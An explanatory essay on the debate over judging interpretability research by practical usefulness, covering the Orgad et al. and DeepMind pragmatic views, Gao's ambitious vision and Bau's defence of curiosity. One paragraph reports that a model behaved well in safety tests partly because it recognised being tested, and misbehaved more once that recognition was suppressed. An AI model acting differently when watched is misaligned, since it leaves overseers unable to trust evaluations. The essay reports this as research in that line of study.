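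*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) collects individual successes of interpretability research. In one, robotics researchers estimated how much each training demonstration helped or harmed a robot's performance, and achieved the best results so far with 33% of the original data. In another, research on induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, a language model architecture without attention. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Earlier architectures of Mamba's type had no comparable mechanism. According to the paper, such successes are a fairly small part of the literature.

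### Should practical use be the standard?

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by whether it guides actions outside the field. They rate a study on how precisely it describes an action and how well it has tested that action. A method for editing a fact in a model, with measurements of what else changes, rates high on both scales, while a remark like "This could help with safety" rates low.

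A tool for improving a model should be compared with ordinary alternatives, but many interpretability papers don't make this comparison. If an engineer wants a model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably, an intervention on its features should beat a better prompt or a little fine-tuning. In the AxBench benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods. Voita and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2019, between a model with some attention heads pruned and small models trained from scratch. But they didn't use their explanations of the heads to decide which to prune, so even the gain from pruning is little evidence for the value of explanation.

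Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports a similar change of mind. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how well they reconstructed hidden states. In retrospect, it learned more from practical tests. For instance, it tested its prediction that classifiers built on sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found that this was mostly false. The team still recommends sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to study, it prefers a dataset made for the purpose.

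The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's safety tests, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's hidden states, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the direction with a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoder features did no better. The result was useful even though the researchers understood only a small part of what the model was doing. But altering hidden states can itself cause bad behaviour, and Google DeepMind calls ruling this out a core difficulty.

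Other researchers defend understanding as a goal. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) aims for a full understanding of how neural networks work, which Gao argues would make it much easier to work out what is really going on in a model. Gao points to progress in finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of a model's mechanisms. The Google DeepMind team doubts that anyone will get close to a complete description soon, partly because of self-repair, which prevents researchers from getting clear answers when they remove a component. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side has a point but misses something, and credits the pragmatic side with insisting on real behaviour and data.

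In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) argues for research driven by curiosity, using the example of Venetian glass. In 1600, glassmakers in Murano produced useful lenses for spectacles. Galileo used such lenses to build a telescope and persuaded the Venetian senate of its military value. He then pointed it at the sky for no practical reason and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks language models offer a similar opportunity, because they are the first example of intelligence other than our own that researchers can take apart, and that questions such as what it means to think deserve study even if the answers have no use. A reader objected that Galileo was trying to settle a dispute about the solar system, not satisfying idle curiosity, and Bau agreed and changed the text. Some respondents to Mosbach and colleagues' survey described their interest more casually, with one writing, "It's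 cool! That's enough for me."

The two sides partly agree, since Orgad and colleagues do not require every study to be immediately useful. They note that an early description of feed-forward networks as a kind of memory came with no recommended action but later inspired methods for editing facts in models. Google DeepMind accepts a correct, falsifiable prediction as evidence of progress, even if it has no obvious use. By that standard, the filler-gap experiments on shared grammatical mechanisms provide evidence of progress, although they did not improve a model.

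It is less clear how linguistics fits the definition that Orgad and colleagues use. Their definition covers a study in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any person, and taught them to grandmasters. The grandmasters improved, although the program did not. A linguist who revises a theory of grammar because of what she found in a model has acted on an explanation in much the same way. But while the grandmasters could test the new ideas in play, she would also need evidence that the revised theory holds for human speakers.
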